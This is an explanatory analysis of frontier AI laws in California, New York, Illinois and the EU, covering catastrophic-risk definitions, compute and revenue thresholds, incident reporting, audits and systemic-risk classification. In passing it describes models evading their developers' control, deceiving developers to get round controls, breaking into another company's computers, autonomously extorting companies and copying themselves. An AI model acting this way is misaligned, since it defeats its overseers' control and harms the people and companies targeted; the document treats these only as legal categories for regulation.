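California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define an AI catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers have to assess dangers that could cause harm on this scale if they are covered by the laws, which depends on their training compute and revenue.

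### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature first tried to regulate the most powerful models in 2024, with SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, drawing on Biden's Executive Order 14110 and adopting its figure of 10^26 operations. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's targets as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

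The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because both conditions had to hold, falling prices would have raised the amount of compute a model needed to be covered. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill, which would then cover only models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

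The bill called the worst outcomes "critical harms". They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that a model committed on its own. The bill did not set a number for mass casualties.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer would also have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The bill's strongest provision would have banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not state how likely a harm had to be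 before the risk became unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models, but a general-purpose model can't be judged by the setting where it is used, because it has no single one. A law requiring models of every size to be tested for dangerous abilities would have covered many more companies than SB 1047.

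A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold. Its duties are much lighter, so it matters less if the threshold covers a harmless model. Under SB 1047, a developer that could not satisfy a court about the risk might have had to keep such a model off the market, whereas the new law requires the developer to publish more documents.

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

The new law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A legislative database reproduces its text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A danger is a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets all of these conditions:

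- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It arises from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- This would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

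SB 53 does not combine its two measures of harm. An attack that killed 40 people, injured nobody else and destroyed property worth $900 million would meet neither threshold. Losses in share value do not count, so a stock market crash of any size is not a catastrophe under the law.

The definition covers expert help with a weapon even if a human does everything else, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to find flaws in hospital software and then directed the attack itself, the resulting deaths would probably fall outside the definition, however many there were. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

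SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one.

### Sixty deaths in one incident, or thirty in each of two

Suppose a terrorist kills 60 people with a toxin that a frontier model helped him make, and no public source would have given him the same help. The definition covers this kind of harm. If two unrelated terrorists got such help and killed 30 people each, the death toll would be the same, but neither incident would meet the threshold, and the law does not combine deaths from separate incidents.

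SB 53 does not define an "incident". If one person made a single batch of toxin and released it in two cities a week apart, lawyers could argue that this was one incident or two.

The difference between the two cases is smaller when a developer assesses a model in advance, as the law intends. A toxin that kills 30 people in one place might kill 60 in a more crowded one, so a developer that foresees the smaller attack should usually consider the larger one too. The single-incident rule leaves a bigger gap for crimes that are small but easy to repeat. If a model acting on its own extorted $20 million from each of 100 companies in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

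Without the rule, however, the category could become too broad to be useful. Small thefts involving a popular model could add up to $1 billion over several years, and almost every widely used model might then count as posing a catastrophic risk.

The law separately defines the incidents that developers must report, and parts of that definition have no 50-person minimum. A developer must report any death or bodily injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The table applies both definitions to the two cases and two variations.

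| What happens | Catastrophic harm under SB 53? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker kills 60 people with a weapon the model helped to make | Yes | Yes |
| Two attackers kill 30 people each with such weapons | No, each incident is too small | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a model twice, and 30 people die each time | No, each incident is too small | Yes, both times |
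| Hackers who direct a model themselves kill 60 people | Probably not, because humans directed the attack | Probably not |

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a late draft of the bill, explains that legislators narrowed the reportable incidents towards cases of actual harm. A developer can therefore keep many near misses to itself. If a model broke into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, and nobody was injured, the developer would generally have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

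### Who has to comply, and how likely is too likely

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

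The number of people a model could kill does not affect whether the law covers it. A small model that gave expert help with nerve agents would be outside the law, even if its developer knew that it could contribute to thousands of deaths, and no state official could designate it for coverage. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations cannot rebut the model's classification, even if every test suggests that the model is harmless. Someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it with little computing power to remove its safeguards is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition requires that person to have used the necessary computing power.

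SB 53 also does not state how likely a catastrophe has to be, only how severe. The words "foreseeable and material" presumably exclude far-fetched dangers, but a court could not tell from them whether a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 is material.

Large developers have to fill this gap themselves. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose two companies test how often novices can complete the steps for making a known pathogen with a model's help. One sets its threshold at a 50% success rate, and the other at 90%. A model that gets novices to 70% exceeds only the first company's threshold, and both companies can comply with the law.

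A company whose new model crosses the company's own threshold could also change that threshold. It would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, which might embarrass it. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the new threshold.

### Duties and penalties in California

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

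SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, including models the public has never used.

SB 53 does not ban the release of any model. A large developer could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and still release the model if its framework allowed it.

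The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller developers would not face it for hiding a fatal loss of control, although they must also report one.

### New York moves towards California's model

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on compute, regardless of their revenue.

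Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

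The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the cases of 60 deaths and twice 30 deaths have the same results under both laws. It also uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and drops the ban on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

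New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks, while California only requires them to describe their approach. The extra detail could make the law easier to enforce, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

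The RAISE Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay its running costs. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, and the Illinois definitions of harm, compute and revenue match those in the California and New York laws. Illinois is the first of the three states to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

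| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that developers follow their frameworks. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, how well its internal controls work and where it has materially deviated from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary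 and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The audit also covers only compliance. Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose the facts and investors judge them. If a company set its danger threshold at a 90% success rate for novices, an auditor could confirm that the company had kept to it, but the Act does not direct the auditor to decide whether 90% was too high.

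California's legislators had considered audits as well. Under an earlier draft of the bill, audits would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*. The final law does not require them. In New York, a senator introduced a bill in May 2026 to add outside verification to the RAISE Act. The bill-tracking site Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to committee.

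### How enforcement would become visible

The Illinois and New York framework duties start too late to have been enforced in 2026. California's duties, under SB 53, could have been enforced from January of that year. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and only through a civil lawsuit, which would normally be public.

Incident reports are harder for outsiders to track because all three states exempt them from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. New York's first report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Until then, outsiders may not be able to tell whether developers reported few incidents because little went wrong, because the definition excludes most near misses, or because they did not comply.

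The federal government could stop the state laws before much of this information appears. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House has also urged Congress to override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

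### For and against revenue as a trigger

Supporters of a revenue threshold want to spare small companies. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a revenue test of $100 million, which legislators added to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to the committee's analysis. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. If a framework and its assessments cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% at one with $50 million.

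Revenue is also a rough measure of reach, since a company with large sales usually has many customers, and more users mean more opportunities for misuse. A company can easily determine its own revenue, and one with high revenue can afford safety work.

But a company that can train a frontier model rarely has a small budget. At the chip prices used above, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so spending $5 million on compliance would add less than 4%. The compute threshold already excludes most companies with modest budgets, so the revenue test mainly exempts well-funded companies that have not sold much yet.

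Some of those companies could have very capable models. A laboratory might raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents and, if it released the model, publish a basic report. It would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. A manufacturer with $20 billion in sales that trained a weaker frontier model for its own engineers would have all the duties of a large developer.

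The revenue test also takes effect with a delay. If the laboratory started selling its model in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would not count as large until January 2028. A developer that gives its model away might never count as large, even if millions of people download it. The affiliate rule prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

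New York's original test would have covered the laboratory once it had spent $100 million on compute. Compute spending tracks the development of powerful models more closely than revenue does, but outsiders may find it harder to verify. Legislators could also cover any company that met either the spending test or the revenue test.

California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from the smaller companies it spared, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether companies can tell early on that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute and money over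 tests of dangerous capabilities, which are complex and come later. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt any changes the department recommends.

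## The EU AI Act: how a model becomes a model with systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it is about as capable as the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. Lawyers disagree about whether capability alone is enough or the Commission must also show that the model poses a systemic risk. The Act has no threshold of harm equivalent to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that the three state laws use.

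### The two definitions

Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that met it in 2024 could fall below it by 2026 without changing.

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk". In the European Commission's edition, a risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
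- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on a model and the customers who use them.

Under California's law, two attacks that kill 30 people each do not count as a catastrophe, because each incident is too small. The EU definition has no single-incident rule, so a regulator could consider both attacks together. But the Act does not define "significant", so it is unclear from the text whether 60 deaths would be enough.

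The value-chain condition fits a flaw in a model that many companies build on, because the flaw can appear in all their products. It fits less well when a terrorist wants help with a toxin, since he may need only one chatbot. The drafters evidently meant to include this danger too, because Recital 110 mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists disruption of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes, models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

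### Two routes into the category

A model can qualify under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, by having high-impact capabilities or by a decision of the Commission.

| | High-impact capabilities | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from scientists |
| Main evidence | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Criteria such as the number of users, autonomy and access to tools |
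| When duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| How to contest it | Arguments submitted with the notification | A request for reassessment after six months |

The Act calls for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to evaluate capabilities, but the only number it specifies is a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

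The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. It could lower the threshold as well as raise it, which the US Commerce Department could not do under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), worked with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks. Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), but the Commission's updated text marks no changes to Articles 51 or 52.

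The lack of benchmarks leaves a gap for efficient models. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models in the world. It has high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64), so Article 51 classifies it as a model with systemic risk and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute as the only trigger for notification, apart from a related rule for firms that modify an existing advanced model. A provider that followed the guidelines would not notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model itself.

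### Notification before the model exists

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when its model meets the condition for classification as a model with systemic risk or when the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins.

Suppose a company estimates in March that a model it will start training in May will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It must notify within two weeks of making this estimate, so the notification is due before training starts. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it.

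A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its training compute. If it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add 2 × 10^24 of further training, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts when the company can reasonably foresee this. Renaming the improved version does not reset the count, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

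If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody had previously recognised as having systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*.

### What a provider can argue in a rebuttal

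Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", even though it meets the condition for classification. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts arguments that the model's capabilities are weak but rules out arguments that its safeguards are strong.

The EU AI Act treats a model with safeguards as still posing systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. Biden's Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards in the same way. The rule is sensible because a provider that could leave the category when its safeguards worked would lose the legal duty to maintain them. The provider can still use its safeguards to meet the duties that come with the category.

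A provider that bases its argument on capabilities has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. It strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data, expected use of tools and context length (how much text it can handle at once).

The provider's evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should be easier to defend than one trained with 5 × 10^25. A provider near the threshold has a better case as the best models improve, because its model is compared with them rather than with a fixed level of ability.

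The early deadline makes this harder. A provider must submit its arguments with the notification, possibly before training has begun. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A provider that notifies in January about a model due in August may have to compare its forecast for the model with January's best models, even if better ones will exist by August.

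Forecasts can also miss abilities that emerge during training. The law firm DLA Piper points out that it can be hard to prove that such abilities have not appeared and will not appear. It adds that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the "most advanced".

Filing a rebuttal does not postpone a provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable than forecast. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

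The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), found that the final guidelines give more detail than an earlier working paper on how a provider can contest its model's classification. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider with exceptionally strong safeguards could therefore ask the EU courts to reject the Commission's position.

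### Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact

A model can be designated as having systemic risk even if it has not crossed the compute threshold. According to Recital 111, the criteria in Annex XIII include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Under the annex as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

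Autonomy and tools matter because a model that can act does more than one that only answers questions. In an answer about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the European Commission says these two factors can be decisive. For example, the Commission could designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP as a model with systemic risk if it can send payments, change software and run for days without supervision, and thousands of European companies use it. This could happen even if larger models beat it on every benchmark.

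The Commission has to make an overall assessment, without a formula like the Basel score for banks. Recital 111 does not list the probability of harm among its criteria, although several of them affect it. Dodd-Frank's list of factors for designating financial firms also omits it, which led to the dispute over MetLife. The Commission could avoid a similar dispute by explaining in its decisions what role probability plays.

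A provider can first ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. Each request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original designation was a mistake would therefore have to challenge it in court.

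This procedure applies only to models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that was classified through the compute presumption and has since fallen far behind the most capable models. The provider could argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities, but the Act sets no time or procedure for doing so.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

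A panel of independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model, which is useful when people discover its capabilities only after release. The panel has 60 members and had first met by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the panel to issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. Under the implementing rules in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, which means at least 31 votes if there are 60 members.

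After an alert, the Commission may investigate once it has informed the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then decides for itself whether to classify the model as having systemic risk. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because Recital 113 describes alerts as a way to find models that meet the conditions for classification, but Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk and not after an alert that a model meets those conditions. This probably matters little in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after any alert.

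### Does capability suffice?

Article 51 supports the view that high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model "shall be classified" in the category if it meets "any" of the conditions, and one of them is having high-impact capabilities. According to Recital 111, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should be considered to present those risks. On this reading, the legislators have already inferred risk from capability, and the Commission does not have to do so again for each model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule in much the same way.

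Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) that capability is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. They imagine a model that is among the most advanced but has near-perfect guardrails and presents no real systemic risk. A test based on capability alone would still classify this model as systemically risky. They therefore read Article 51 together with Article 3(65), so that a model must also present a risk that is significant, specific to its capabilities and able to spread.

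Recital 110 gives this argument some support because it makes systemic risk depend on more than capability, including a model's reliability and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. A regulator who classified models by capability alone would ignore these factors. But they could matter only after classification, when the provider decides how to reduce the model's risk, so the recital does not settle the dispute.

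Article 52 is better evidence for the view of Hacker and colleagues. It lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition, which would be pointless if capability always determined systemic risk. The Commission agrees in its guidelines that such cases may exist.

The same article, however, requires the provider to demonstrate the absence of risk, and the model stays in the category if the provider fails. This burden would make little sense if the Commission first had to prove that the risk existed. Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, also provides for a presumption that a model meeting the threshold for high-impact capabilities is a model with systemic risk.

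The text as a whole best fits an interpretation between the two. High-impact capabilities put a model in the category, and the provider can get it out by proving that it presents no systemic risk. The table shows what each interpretation would require.

| Case | Capability suffices | Systemic risk must also be shown | Capability creates a presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 FLOP, no rebuttal | Commission relies on compute | Commission relies on compute for capability and must prove a systemic risk | Commission relies on compute |
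| Model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best | Commission proves capability | Commission proves capability and a systemic risk | Commission proves capability |
| Advanced model whose provider proves it presents no systemic risk | Stays in | Stays out | Leaves |

Proving systemic risk would be much harder than proving capability, because tests of a model cannot show who might misuse it or how well potential victims can defend themselves. If the courts required strong proof of systemic risk for every model, the Commission might be able to classify only a few models before one did serious harm.

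### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models

Anyone who has to prove or disprove a systemic risk also needs to know what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means. Hacker and colleagues consider three possible meanings.

The word could refer to whole categories of risk, in which case very little would qualify, because older models can also contribute to cyberattacks and disinformation. It could instead include any risk from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Even the ability to produce text would then count, which would make the category very broad.

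Hacker and colleagues conclude that the current law best supports a reading based on the level of risk, under which a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose an older model raises the yearly chance of a large biological attack by 1 in 100,000, and an advanced model raises it by 1 in 10,000. The risk would count as specific because the advanced model's increase is ten times as large. If both models raised the chance by 1 in 10,000, the risk would not count as specific, even though the older model would be more dangerous than in the first case.

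They do not think the law should work this way, because older and less advanced models can also do widespread damage. Their example is image models that people use to create fake nude pictures of others. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model may lose its classification because a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model still poses the same risk and people use it in the same way.

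In its General FAQ, the Commission expects the set of models classified as posing systemic risk to change as the state of the art advances and as society potentially adapts. Adaptation is plausible for some cyber risks, since companies can repair the software flaws that a particular model can find. Adaptation is less plausible for biological risks, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen remains just as useful to them after a better model appears.

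The specificity requirement also fits poorly with designation for impact. A mediocre model with hundreds of millions of users could have as much impact as an advanced one. Recital 111 clearly allows classification based on reach, but a risk that comes from popularity is hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission had to prove every part of the definition, it might be unable to designate the popular but less capable models for which this power seems most useful.

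Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and separately state which models have extra duties, using compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Legislators could still exempt small firms or focus on the most likely sources of harm, but they would no longer imply that other models cannot cause it.

### Why the Act refers to public security

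The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power to do so. The treaty provision behind the rules on general-purpose models concerns the internal market, which helps explain why Article 3(65) requires an impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues worry that this requirement could exclude harm to elections or personal dignity that has little economic effect. They prefer a broad interpretation, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market.

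Biden could define his category by the danger to national security because defence is a federal responsibility in the United States. The EU's legislators had no such general power, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. They instead used "public security", a term already in the treaties. Member states may, for example, restrict trade in goods on grounds of public security.

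Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

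The national security exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on the harm a model could do. A commercial chatbot's provider must still consider whether terrorists could use it to make a weapon or a hostile state could use it to attack a power grid, even though both are also national security matters.

If a provider sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry, a system that the ministry uses only for military planning falls outside the Act. The underlying model stays in the systemic-risk category because the provider also sells it for civilian use. A system that police use to investigate ordinary crime is not excluded, because this is not exclusively a military, defence or national security purpose.

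It is not certain that the Act exempts a general-purpose model built only for an army, because Article 2(3) exempts military AI "systems", whereas the rules on systemic risk concern "models". A court would probably still exempt such a model, given the member states' responsibility for national security. The supplier would have to comply with the Act if it later offered the model to companies.

Some uses are hard to classify as either public or national security. A government agency that uses a model to protect hospitals from foreign hackers could describe its purpose as either one. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, identifies this difficulty and argues that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. Negotiators agreed on the exception in the final stages of their talks, and the EU courts could still narrow it.

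### No public list so far

As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model as having systemic risk under the AI Act, or to have published the list of such models that Article 52(6) requires. The article obliges the Commission to keep the list up to date but sets no deadline for publishing it.

In August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which classifies a service by its number of users (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The decision did not classify any of the models behind ChatGPT under the AI Act.

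A model with high-impact capabilities enters the category without a Commission decision, so the category may contain models even though none has been designated. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models received them, but the Commission did not name the companies.

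Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which models the Commission treats as having systemic risk, or whether a model is not classified because its provider successfully rebutted the classification or because the provider failed to notify the Commission. Article 52(6) allows the Commission to protect trade secrets, which may justify leaving out a model that a company has notified but not yet announced, but is a weak reason to leave out one that millions of people already use.

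## The 10^25 compute line and the models on either side of it

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders often have to estimate which models are above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Estimating the compute behind Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that process the token, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

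| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with the threshold | 3.8 times it | one-third of it |

Anyone can download Meta's Llama or DeepSeek-V3, but only Llama is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only active parameters when estimating training compute. If all 671 billion counted, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

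The other method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the share between 20% and 60% in practice, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the share could be wrong by a factor of three.

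Even with good information, the two methods give different estimates. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and the other gives 1.12 × 10^25, the provider could choose the method that keeps its model out of the category. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together). In this example, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

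### Deciding which computation counts

Modern training involves much more than one long run, and the Act does not define precisely which computation counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. They would exclude failed experiments, which they regard as research that benefits the whole field.

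Distillation is a difficult case because a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", which can give the student abilities that would otherwise take far more computation. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes the same tokens to give the student the probability of each possible next word, that takes another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count both, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the threshold. They would not count the computation used to train the teacher, which alone might be several times the threshold.

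If the teacher instead generates ordinary text for the student to learn from, Erben and colleagues would exclude all of the teacher's compute, because other developers could reuse the text for other models. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111 of the Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the total. The student's total could therefore be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP or several times as much, depending on which rule the Commission applies.

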